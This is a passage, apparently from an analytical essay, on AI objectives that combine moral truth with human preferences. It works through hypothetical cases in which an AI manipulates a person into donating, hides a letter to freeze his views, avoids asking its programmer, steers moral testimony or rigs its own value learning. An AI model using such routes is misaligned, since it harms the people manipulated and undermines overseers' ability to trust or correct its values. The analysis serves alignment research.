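With future preferences, even a cost of 12 doesn't protect Frank if w is low, because M then has too little influence on the total. Without a moral cost, neither target protects him if w is high, because P then has too little influence. Either target combined with a cost of 12 protects him at every weight. So a moral cost can protect people where the targets alone don't, provided it outweighs the moral good the manipulation would do.

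That condition is hard to guarantee in a weighted sum. If the donation did three times as much good, manipulation's score under M would be 30 − 12 = 18, and an AI using present preferences would favor manipulation whenever w was above 0.18. Uncertainty about morality also weakens the protection. An AI that is only 50% confident that the moral penalty is 12, and otherwise thinks it is zero, would use an expected penalty of 6. Designers would need a rule that isn't a sum to make manipulation unacceptable however much good it did.

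A smaller moral penalty for manipulation can be enough if the AI has an honest alternative. Suppose a truthful argument for the charity has a 40% chance of convincing Frank and carries no moral penalty. With c = 0, whenever the honest argument is worth making, manipulation scores higher because it always works. The present-preference target doesn't help, since the donation scores −4 on it however the AI changed Frank's mind. But with c = 6, manipulation never scores higher than the better of making the honest argument and doing nothing. At w = 0.8, for example, the honest argument scores 0.4 × 7.2 = 2.88 and manipulation scores 7.2 − 4.8 = 2.4. An AI that can persuade people honestly therefore has less reason to manipulate them, though a more capable AI may also be better at manipulation.

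### Moral reasons in favour of influence

Moral truth could also require an AI to change people's minds. Frank's reluctance to give might be a moral mistake, and some preferences are worse, such as a wish to exclude people of another race. *Constructive Alignment* points out that schools, public health campaigns and therapists all try to change certain preferences, including those shaped by misinformation or addiction. The paper adds that when people's preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, intervention may be needed to preserve their agency. If M gives moral weight to such changes, the AI has a reason to bring them about, and honest persuasion may not be the most effective way.

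Moral realism can also be a reason to choose a high w. The forum post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that if objective morality exists, one should probably serve it rather than what humans want. Anyone convinced by this will want w close to 1, where neither target has much effect.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, arguing that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Its values would differ from ours only where ours are wrong. The paper calls this kind of alignment voluntary because the AI adopts the values as a rational agent and nobody imposes them, but it isn't voluntary for Frank. If he is morally mistaken about his savings, such an AI would have a reason to overrule him, and only a moral objection to manipulation would stop it from manipulating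 him to do so.

These arguments show that realism alone doesn't determine whether moral truth would favour manipulation overall. A designer who relies on M to prevent manipulation needs to know that manipulation is wrong, roughly how wrong it is, and that the AI's version of M reflects both.

### Keeping the preference component unchanged

A rolling present-preference target gives an AI with foresight a reason to keep people from changing their minds, even in a mixed objective. Suppose plan *a* scores highest now and plan *b* will score highest after P changes. Under the present objective, *b* can't score higher than *a*. If it scores lower, the AI gains by keeping P as it is. Adding M doesn't affect this argument, because M is the same before and after the change.

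To see this incentive without the behaviour route, suppose an AI controls Frank's savings and decides each month whether to make the donation. The weight on M is 0.2. Frank opposes donating, so a donation scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.2, and the AI doesn't make one. If Frank came to favour it, a donation would score 2 + 4.8 = 6.8, and the AI would give every month. By its present objective, each of those donations would score −1.2. The AI therefore gains by keeping Frank from changing his mind, perhaps by hiding an honest letter the charity sent him. If he favoured donating from the start, the AI would instead gain by keeping him in favour.

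At w = 0.5 both incentives disappear, because a donation scores 3 if Frank opposes it and 8 if he favours it, so the AI donates either way. A larger weight on M can thus remove the incentive to preserve P, but only because Frank's wishes no longer affect what the AI does with his money.

The general results in the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues extend to this case, because one can treat the whole of U as the reward function and the preferences in P as the settings that may change. If M depends only on the state of the outside world, and the paper's other assumptions hold, an agent that accounts for later changes may still want to preserve P but has no other instrumental goal involving P. An agent that ignores later changes has no reason to preserve P. With a counterfactual-preference target, real changes in Frank's mind don't alter the preferences in P, so the AI has no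 reason to prevent those changes in order to preserve P.

The extension fails if M scores attitudes, because changing a person's attitudes would then change M directly. It also fails if Frank controls his own savings. An AI with w = 0.5 would then have an incentive to change his mind, because his decision would determine whether the charity got the money.

### Constructive Alignment and its constraints

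*Constructive Alignment* proposes a mixed target, R*(τ), defined as a person's true experienced well-being over a trajectory τ. A trajectory is the full course of events along with the person's changing preferences and beliefs. R* includes both objective dimensions of human flourishing and subjective preference satisfaction, but the paper gives no formula for combining them, so it specifies no weight w. The AI can't observe R*, so it has to maximise an estimate of it.

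This target is narrower than the M in Frank's example because it covers only what is good for the person the AI interacts with. The benefit to the charity's recipients wouldn't count, so Frank's donation would raise the flourishing part only if generosity made his own life better. The same problem can still arise. If an AI could make Frank healthier by making him ashamed of his habits, the change would score well on flourishing even if he wanted to be left alone.

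The paper also doesn't specify which of a person's successive preferences count toward satisfaction. On the most natural reading of "experienced well-being", satisfaction would be scored in real time, which leaves the scoring route open. The paper acknowledges that maximising its estimate without limits could lead to manipulation, and it relies on five constraints, which it calls meta-preferences, to rule out unacceptable policies before the AI maximises anything.

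Unlike a moral cost, these constraints rule out any policy that violates them, however much good it would do. *Bounded influence* is the most relevant to Frank. It compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the gap at any time and the total gap over the whole period. If Frank's rating of the donation represents his preferences, the manipulation moves it to +6, while the expected rating without the AI is −1. The gap is 7, so any limit below 7 would rule out the manipulation, even at w = 1.

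This constraint compares average ratings, so a policy could pass even if it pushed Frank's rating up or down by the same amount with equal probability. The result also depends on the baseline, for which the paper suggests minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, where a good teacher would be expected to change what pupils want.

The other four constraints would protect Frank in some cases:

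- *Epistemic integrity* requires that errors in the beliefs behind his preferences don't grow. It rules out lying to him about the charity, but it might allow guilt trips or a selective choice of true facts. It covers only factual errors, so it doesn't treat his moral disagreement with the AI as something to correct.
- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between his immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values. A donation that he made on impulse, against his plan to support his family, could violate it. A more thorough manipulation that changed the plan as well might not.
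- *Reflective endorsement* requires that he doesn't regret the result when judging by his final preferences. The manipulation would pass this test, because he ends up in favour of the donation.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* asks the AI to keep his options open when it is unsure what he wants. Giving away all his savings would remove many options, so this counts against the donation.

The paper presents the constraints as one possible set and doesn't specify their limits, measures or baselines, so we can't yet tell from it what would happen to Frank. But it suggests a different use for moral truth, in which some moral judgements are used to decide which kinds of influence are allowed and others to decide what the AI should aim for. Together with a protected P, a strict limit on influence could prevent manipulation that a weighted sum would reward.

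In a related proposal for language models, *Position* (2026) recommends that developers train models on people's longer-term well-being as well as their preferences, and represent the competing goals openly, so that optimizing for engagement doesn't covertly set the balance between them. Users would choose a role for the model, such as concierge, collaborator or coach, and would have to opt in before it put longer-term outcomes ahead of their comfort. If Diana chose a coach, her choice would include being nudged when tired, and a present-preference target could count that choice in the coach's favour.

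The paper also recommends that developers repeat the same well-being tests after each major update, to see whether users' endorsement or disagreement has shifted and whether later harms have increased. Developers would need to interpret the results carefully, because an update that led the model to manipulate people as it manipulated Frank might raise endorsement and reduce disagreement.

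## Moral limits on preference satisfaction, and preferences as a fallback

In a weighted sum, a large enough moral gain can justify manipulating someone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses several objectives that combine moral truth and preferences without simply adding them up. Because an AI's designers may be wrong about morality and even about what they want, he suggests describing the goal indirectly and leaving the AI, which would be far more intelligent than they are, to work out what that goal requires.

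One such goal is *moral rightness*. As Olle Häggström (2014) summarises it, the AI would try to find out what is objectively right, which people have so far failed to do, and adopt it as its own values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, call this kind of goal an indirect normative target because the designers name a standard without saying which moral theory meets it. Moral rightness is the mixed objective at w = 1, so neither preference target would have any effect. Bostrom sees an advantage in this, since people might have odious wishes even after long reflection, but he adds that the result could be extremely harmful to us.

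### What people would want on reflection

Bostrom's main alternative is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only on wishes that it could predict with some confidence and that most people would share. It would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer the future toward one idea of the good.

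Targeting people's extrapolated wishes, meaning what they would want if they were better informed, addresses a problem that neither preference target could solve. Better-informed versions of the clickbait reader and Derek would foresee what the actual people did not. But extrapolated wishes resemble the privileged reward that Carroll and colleagues studied, and an AI can still gain by influencing people to act in ways that fulfill those wishes.

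The AI could also change the people whose wishes it extrapolates. If it repeated the extrapolation each year, starting from people as they then were, it could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then work out what a wiser conspiracy theorist would want. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this by running the extrapolation only once, then handing over to whatever arrangement the extrapolated wishes call for. It is therefore close to a frozen present-preference target, but with idealised preferences instead of actual ones.

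Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out the theory that extrapolated wishes define what is good. On this theory, asking what is right means asking what our current way of making decisions would lead to after such improvements. Bostrom doesn't make this claim. If the theory is correct, M is itself a kind of preference component, and designers must protect its starting point too.

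### Preferences within moral limits

Bostrom's *moral permissibility* goal tells the AI to choose, from the morally permissible acts, the one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. If moral realism is false, the AI shuts itself down. The same structure works with a present- or counterfactual-preference target:

maximise P(x; θ*) over the permissible acts only.

M determines which acts are permitted but adds nothing to their scores, so the term w·ΔM disappears. Suppose an AI could manipulate Frank into a donation worth +10 morally and −4 by his present preferences. If manipulation is impermissible, the AI can't do it, however much good the charity would do with the money. If manipulation is permissible, the AI still won't manipulate Frank, because it ranks permitted acts by P and leaving him alone scores higher.

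Charlie does need the moral limit, because both preference targets reward making him anxious about dehydration and only a moral ban would stop the AI. The targets also give the AI fewer reasons to look for loopholes in the ban. An AI scored by live preferences could gain from almost any change in Bob's tastes that made him easier to please, so it would look for methods that barely counted as permissible. Dale and Saad describe a similar problem with forbidding an AI to reason from certain premises, since a capable system can probably reformulate the argument. Under either preference target, the AI has a motive to look for loopholes only when people's changed behaviour would serve their original preferences.

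One loophole comes from consent. Suppose Frank's neighbours want a footpath across his garden. By everyone's present preferences the path scores +20 for them and −4 for him, but building it is permissible only if he agrees. The AI then gains by changing his mind:

AI's action → Frank's attitude → what is permissible → footpath → P.

Neither target blocks this manipulation, because the gain comes from the neighbours' unchanged preferences. The filter must either rule out the manipulation or treat the consent it produces as invalid.

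### When only the best act is permissible

How much room the filter leaves for preferences depends on how demanding morality is. Bostrom contrasts an ethics that permits anything within a few basic constraints with one that permits only the act with the best consequences. To see what lies between them, suppose an act is permissible if its moral score comes within k points of the best available:

M(a) ≥ M_best − k.

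If manipulating Frank scores 10 and leaving him alone scores 0, the AI may leave him alone only if k is at least 10. Below that, it must manipulate him, however strongly he objects. If the donation did ten times as much good, k would have to be at least 100. At k = 0, only the best act is permissible and preferences only break ties, so neither target protects anyone, even though both work as designed.

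Bostrom's example is hedonistic consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that followed it might turn all the matter it could reach into machinery for producing pleasure. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

He would rather set aside the Milky Way for people and leave the other hundred billion or so galaxies to the moral goal. That makes k enormous in absolute terms but a tiny fraction of the best possible score. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a post from an online reading group on the book, one reader reports Häggström's view that people would be monsters to ask for even that much. The reader finds this attitude uncaring, given how uncertain the project would be. Another reader points out that some moralities conflict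 even if each gets its own galaxies. If people in the Milky Way prized a noble struggle that caused more suffering than happiness, it would be wrong under a morality concerned only with suffering, wherever it took place.

A preference target would protect people in the reserved galaxy as long as their choices had no effect on other galaxies. If they could vote to claim more galaxies, the AI would have a moral reason to change how they voted.

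A reader in the same discussion argues that morality mainly restricts, so it should rule out some of an AI's goals but not supply any. The reply is that an agent with perfect foresight would find that almost any choice, including doing nothing, eventually harms somebody, so it would have to weigh harms against each other.

An AI that is unsure what morality permits faces a similar choice. If it must be certain that an act is permissible, it can do almost nothing, but if 95% confidence is enough, it may do something that has a 4% chance of being monstrous. Bostrom thinks the AI needs some way to weigh the probability of wrongdoing against its severity, which means adding up moral considerations again. But the sum can subtract for wrongs without adding anything for moral benefits, so the good the charity does still gives the AI no reason to manipulate Frank. This advantage disappears if failing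 to do good also counts as a wrong.

### Preferences as a fallback

Designers can also tell the AI to follow moral truth if there is any and people's preferences otherwise. Bostrom suggests that an AI told to do what is morally right could revert to extrapolated volition or shut down if it becomes confident enough that there are no suitable moral truths. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AIs to pursue what is objectively best if anything is, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among human values. According to *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, in the newsletter rickmossart, Anthropic has written something similar for its assistant Claude, which it hopes might discover a "true, universal ethics", or failing that a "privileged basin of consensus" among humanity's moral traditions.

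It sounds as if preferences and moral truth never compete in such an objective, since only one of them can apply. But the AI has to act before it knows which. Let r be its credence that there is moral truth. If it maximises expected value, it scores each act by

r·M + (1 − r)·P,

where M is the act's expected score if realism is true and P its expected score if realism is false. This is the weighted sum again, with w = r, and the same thresholds apply. In the basic version of Frank's case, manipulation pays once the AI's credence in realism passes 29% under a present-preference target, or 9% under a counterfactual one. Designers who meant preferences as a safety net would have set a weight without choosing one, and it would move whenever the AI's view of metaethics did.

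If the AI becomes certain that realism is true, r is 1 and the preference target has no weight, as under moral rightness. If it becomes certain that realism is false, only P remains.

A designer could avoid the sum by making the AI switch at a fixed credence, say 50%. Frank's preferences would then protect him from this manipulation at a credence of 40% but not at 60%. This rule resembles My Favourite Theory, which is to follow whichever moral theory one finds most credible. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that My Favourite Theory ignores how much is at stake and that its result depends on how one counts theories. For example, an AI might give ten versions of realism 9% each and the absence of moral truth 10%. If it followed the most credible view, it would act on preferences despite being 90% sure that moral truth exists.

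The expected-value version has the opposite fault, which Newberry and Ord call fanaticism. A theory with huge stakes can dominate a decision even if it is almost certainly false. Suppose the donation would be worth 10,000 points if moral realism were true. An AI with only 0.1% credence in realism would still score the manipulation at about 10 − 4 = +6.

One reply is to rescale M and P so that the distance between the best and worst options is the same for each. If the only options are manipulating Frank and leaving him alone, the threshold becomes 50% under either target, whatever the original stakes. But Newberry and Ord note that such rescaling can violate basic principles of rational choice. Adding a third option that nobody would choose could change the scale, and so change what the AI does to Frank.

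### Would people want the moral truth?

Many people would have a simpler objection to a fallback objective, that the moral truth may be alien to anything they care about. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will probably drift a long way anyway, that people and AIs could agree to let current human values govern the region around Earth and moral truth govern distant space, and that anyone who would want something after ideal reflection already has a reason to want it now.

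The last reply works best if moral facts are what our idealised selves would care about, which a robust realist can't take for granted. Even if the reply is right, Frank gets only the protection his wiser self would ask for.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if taking power away from people is wrong, AIs that reason better about morality will realise this. The same could hold for manipulation. But the post then argues that depriving one person of a democratic say would be worth it to benefit billions of digital minds. An AI that reasoned this way about manipulation would consider it bad but still manipulate people when the benefits were large enough.

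In a more cautious version in Bostrom's notes, the AI would at first use the fallback for nearly everything and act on moral truth only in situations that people felt they fully understood. This keeps the AI on the preference target for longer and doesn't depend on r being low. Dale and Saad raise a problem for realists who want to go further and treat attitude-dependent morality as a back-up whenever realism makes alignment too hard. That would make practical sense, but the difficulty of aligning an AI with independent moral facts is no evidence that morality depends on attitudes.

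### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) sketched another way to act under moral uncertainty, which he developed with Toby Ord. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord add rules that let delegates propose compromises and trade votes on one issue for votes on another. Their rules also have delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a small group has something to offer. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

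Dale and Saad propose a real parliament, made up of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only if most or all members agree. They worry about evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that evolution shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they are true. A single AI might abandon its values in response to such an argument, but a varied group is less likely to be led to the same disaster. As a test, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral outlooks and made-up evidence against the belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and the test would count as a success if at least one voted against it.

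Neither proposal includes a delegate for people's present preferences, but either could. If action requires unanimity, that delegate can block any plan to manipulate Frank. If it requires two thirds, preference delegates need more than a third of the seats to block the plan. Under simple majority rule, they need half the seats, or allies such as delegates for a theory that forbids manipulation. In Charlie's case, the preference delegates would vote for the manipulation, so he would depend entirely on those allies.

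The delegates still need a target protected from manipulation. If they voted by the preferences people would end up with, the other side could win their votes with a plan that made Frank glad to donate.

When preference delegates can't block a plan, they have to bargain. Suppose they hold 40 of 100 seats, and the other 60 belong to a moral theory on which manipulation isn't wrong. The plan scores +10 for the moral delegates and −12 for the preference delegates, who count Frank's objection to being manipulated. The preference delegates could offer to let the AI make an honest argument, which has a 40% chance of persuading him. The moral delegates refuse because that offer is worth 4 to them, less than the 6 they expect from the lottery.

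But suppose the delegates also consider a proposal to spend public money on malaria relief, worth +6 to the moral delegates and −2 to the preference delegates. The preference delegates can offer to support it in return for honesty with Frank.

| | Moral delegates expect | Preference delegates expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery on both issues | 9.6 | −8.4 |
| Honest argument, and malaria relief goes ahead | 10 | −3.6 |

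Both sides gain without anyone having to put moral and preference scores on a common scale. Frank avoids manipulation because his delegates had something to trade. But delegates who represent everyone's preferences would let the AI manipulate Frank if they got enough for other people in exchange, so bargaining gives him no right against manipulation. A veto protects him better, but the delegate would also veto the honest argument, since that argument also leads to a loss by Frank's present preferences.

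Newberry and Ord admit that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the outcome may depend on which options come to a vote. Taking issues one at a time can also leave every delegate worse off. If Frank's case came up before anyone had thought of malaria relief, there would be no trade and the moral delegates would win. Deciding everything at once would solve this, but no one could work out the result. Newberry and Ord reply that avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily involves some inconsistency.

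Dale and Saad's main worries are collusion and groupthink. They consider making members reason and vote separately, but this would prevent the trade that saved Frank, leaving only the required level of agreement to protect him. Their approach also assumes that doing nothing is safe for the time being, which they concede is false in combat or on a motorway. They suggest that humans could hold a veto over some or all decisions. That would add a safeguard, but members who wanted a plan approved would then have an incentive to change the veto holder's mind.

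The table assumes that the preference part of each objective uses a present- or counterfactual-preference target, which closes the scoring route in every row.

| Objective | Behaviour route | Mental-state route | Evidence route | Weight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that forbids manipulation | Closed to manipulation, open to permitted influence | Open to permitted influence, if consent affects what is permissible | Open, through views on what is permissible | No weight to change |
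| Filter that permits only the best act | Open through M | Open if M scores states of mind | Open | No weight to change |
| Fallback, realism unsettled | Open through M and P | Open if M scores states of mind | Open | Open, through credence in realism |
| Fallback, realism accepted as certain | Open through M | Open if M scores states of mind | Open, through views on what morality requires | Closed while certainty lasts |
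| Parliament that needs unanimity | Blocked if it lowers P | Blocked if it lowers P | Open | Closed while preferences keep a seat |
| Parliament that bargains | Open if preference delegates are outvoted or accept a trade | Same, if a moral theory scores states of mind | Open | Open, through the number of seats |

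## Influencing the evidence for moral truth and the weights

All of these designs leave the evidence route open, because none of them gives the AI direct access to moral truth. If there are robust moral facts, moral truth itself has no scoring route, because an AI scored by those facts can't change them by changing people's opinions about them. *Against Coercion* compares such facts to theorems. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly all reach the same result, and persuading mathematicians that the theorem is false doesn't make it false.

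The principles in M have to be objective facts that no agent can change, and many objective facts don't meet that condition. The forum post *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* gives the example of pulsars, a kind of spinning star. No agent can change how many pulsars the galaxy had last year, but a very powerful one could change next year's number by building or destroying some.

But much of the AI's evidence about those principles comes from what people say about right and wrong, which the AI may be able to influence.

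### An agent that avoids asking

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents that learn "moral facts" by asking people. He uses the term for any fact that an agent's programming makes relevant to its morality, and doesn't assume moral realism. A capable agent can often predict people's answers, so it can steer them by choosing whom to ask, when and how. It might wait until people are tired, or ask leading questions. It could also exploit people's different reactions to similar cases, such as pulling a lever to divert a train onto one person and pushing someone in front of the train. In extreme cases it could use bribes or threats.

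The agent may also prefer not to ask what is moral. In a thought experiment from the post *Cake, or death!*, an agent is equally unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is moral before acting. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it causes the deaths without asking.

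This happens because the agent's values change when it hears the answer but not when it merely knows what the answer would be. Armstrong proposes a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. Let C(u) mean that u is the correct utility function. Then for every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

The agent can still learn, but it can't expect any action to shift its values in a particular direction. An agent meets this condition automatically if it treats morality as a fact outside its control and reasons correctly about its evidence.

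### Learning moral truth directly

Everitt and colleagues describe a design for such an agent, which they call *direct learning*. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, Θ_*, which it never observes, and treats what people tell it, D_t, as evidence about Θ_*. To apply this to the moral-truth component, let Θ_* stand for moral truth and D_t for moral testimony, meaning people's statements about what is right. The design needs new versions of the three assumptions behind current-reward-function optimization:

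- *Assumption 1′*: the testimony is private. It affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- *Assumption 2′*: the testimony is uninformative about what the world will do next, because no arrow leads from Θ_* to the state of the world.
- *Assumption 3′*: the score doesn't depend on the testimony.

According to the paper's Claim 4, if Assumptions 1′, 2′ and 3′ all hold, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the testimony is to make it more informative about Θ_*. Under Assumptions 1′ and 3′, every path from the testimony to the score passes through the agent's own later decisions, so the testimony can help only by informing those decisions. Under Assumption 2′, it can inform them only about Θ_*.

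Suppose a panel of ethicists will advise an AI on whether peace of mind or the relief of poverty matters morally. The AI thinks there is a 30% chance that peace of mind is what matters. It scores 10 on M if it promotes peace of mind and that is what matters, and 3 if it relieves poverty and that is what matters. Promoting the wrong one scores 0.

Without advice, the AI does best by promoting peace of mind, for an expected score of 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the panel is right 90% of the time, following its advice gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 3 = 4.59. If the panel were always right, the expected score would be 5.1, so the AI gains by helping the panel think more clearly.

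Steering the panel toward peace of mind would backfire, even though the AI can score higher on that answer. The AI would know it had produced the answer itself, so its credence would stay at 30% and its expected score would fall back to 3.

This fits a general result that, under broad conditions, free evidence about facts can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains this result and proves the first such theorem for agents that are uncertain about their own values, within its own model of how agents refine them. An agent that treats moral truth as a fact can rely on the older result.

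### The assumptions applied to moral testimony

Assumption 1′ fails if people act on their moral opinions. A published verdict from the panel could affect laws and donations, and even if the panel reported in private, its members would act on their conclusions. Either way, people's moral opinions would again affect M through the behaviour route.

In the example, steering the panel lowers the AI's expected score by 1.59 points, because the AI loses the panel's information. If people's response to a verdict in favour of peace of mind would raise M by more than that, the AI's expected score is higher with steering than without it. The more confident the AI already is, the less information it loses by steering. An AI that was certain about morality would have no use for the panel's advice, but it could still gain from the panel's influence over other people.

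Assumption 2′ creates a dilemma for moral realists. If moral truth influences what people believe, it also influences what they do, and so affects the world. If it has no connection with what they believe, their testimony isn't evidence. But violating this assumption is less harmful than violating the first. People's conduct becomes a further source of evidence, and the AI may want testimony that also helps it predict their conduct.

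Assumption 3′ fails on the mental-state route, for example if M gives credit when people approve of how they live.

### How well human judgement tracks moral truth

A direct learning agent also needs a rule for interpreting testimony, the likelihood P(D_{t+1} | Θ_*, S_t, A_t). This is the probability that people would give a certain answer if a certain moral view were true, given the state of the world and the agent's action. As with preferences, the designer has to supply this rule because the agent never observes Θ_* or the resulting rewards.

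A designer might assume that people act more or less rationally toward what they want, but for moral truth, the designer has to specify how often people's moral judgements are correct, and under what conditions. Suppose the designer puts the figure at 80%, and the AI starts out 50% confident that Frank should donate his savings. If one person says "yes", its credence rises to 80%. If ten people independently say "yes", the odds rise to more than a million to one. But if the AI asked a leading question to which almost everyone says "yes" whatever the truth, the ten answers would be almost no evidence.

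The likelihood therefore has to account for the AI's own influence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that the rationality assumption doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. If an agent used the faulty rule both to predict and to interpret people's answers, it wouldn't see that it could steer them, though it might still mislead itself by accident. If its model for predicting answers were more accurate than its model for interpreting them, it could see how to steer people and gain from doing so.

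Experiments suggest that this influence can be large. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed half of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to make harsh ratings more lenient and lenient ratings harsher. In the 26 people with suitable low ratings, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81 among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the participants hadn't noticed the influence.

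The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The sample was small and young, but the design shows why testimony can mislead. The chatbot pushed up or down based on each person's first rating, without regard to the merits of the case, so the later ratings partly reflect its instructions.

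Counterarguments can also reverse a judgement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants changed their verdict on diverting the runaway vehicle after reading a language model's counterargument, and 37% did so on pushing someone in front of it. Some may have read a good argument, so the reversals alone don't show whether their judgement got better or worse. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests a reason for caution, because it found that an AI's reasoned justifications can sway moral judgements because people see the AI as unbiased and "ethically literate".

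### Debunking arguments

Human moral judgement might be a poor guide to moral truth even without influence from AI. Dale and Saad explain evolutionary debunking with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. Joyce argues that our moral sense evolved because it helped people cooperate, and that we can explain it without supposing that any moral claims are true. Sharon Street argues that knowing independent moral truths wouldn't have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to them.

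If these arguments succeed completely, people would give the same answers whatever the moral truth was. A direct learning agent would then learn nothing from testimony and would have no reason to influence it as evidence. But its view of morality would depend entirely on the assumptions its designers started with.

Dale and Saad describe debunking arguments as extremely controversial. Some philosophers object that the arguments would undermine too many other beliefs, and others use them only against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. So designers have no agreed figure for human reliability, and they may need different figures for different moral questions.

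An AI that responds to debunking arguments could also exploit them by looking for those most likely to replace its values with ones it can satisfy more fully. Dale and Saad call this *value tampering*. The AI with the panel might seek out arguments against our concern for the poor and ignore arguments against our concern for peace of mind. A perfect reasoner would correct for having searched selectively, but a system with some freedom in how it updates could use that freedom to change its values gradually, through steps that might each look acceptable even if the whole sequence didn't. Dale and Saad therefore think it is safer for an AI to respond too little to such arguments than too much.

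### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes when an agent can steer what it learns. It defines a learning process ρ as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the full history h of the agent's actions and observations. The agent also has a prior ξ over the environments μ it might be in.

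- The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles the reward function, perhaps only with some probability, and the history merely helps the agent to work out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule η such that P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).
- It is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.
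- It is *riggable* if some policy would change that average.

The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the first answer as final. The payoff is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. The type of learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
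|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If a child's parents agree on which career is right for the child, there is a fact about the right career, and asking either parent reveals it. If the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

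When all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask first. But if the parents disagree, the right career depends on that choice, not on any fact about the world. The process is therefore unriggable but still influenceable.

A chess example shows why this can matter. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by swapping, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong's 2015 paper has a similar case, in which an agent gains by not learning that "the moral value is the hard one". Conservation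 of expected ethics doesn't prevent this, so he strengthens the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

With a riggable process, an agent may accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because this gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father gives 1. Yet the lost point makes asking her worse whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a loss, and that every riggable process would under some relabelling of its reward functions.

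### Parents in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example by training agents with Q-learning on a small grid. From the agent's starting square, money is one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Getting the money earns 10 under the banker reward function, getting the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward function, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The agent gives the two reward functions equal weight until it has asked a parent.

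They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, which uses the answer it would have heard if it had followed a fixed default policy of going to the mother. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, just as the counterfactual reward function does. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
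|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

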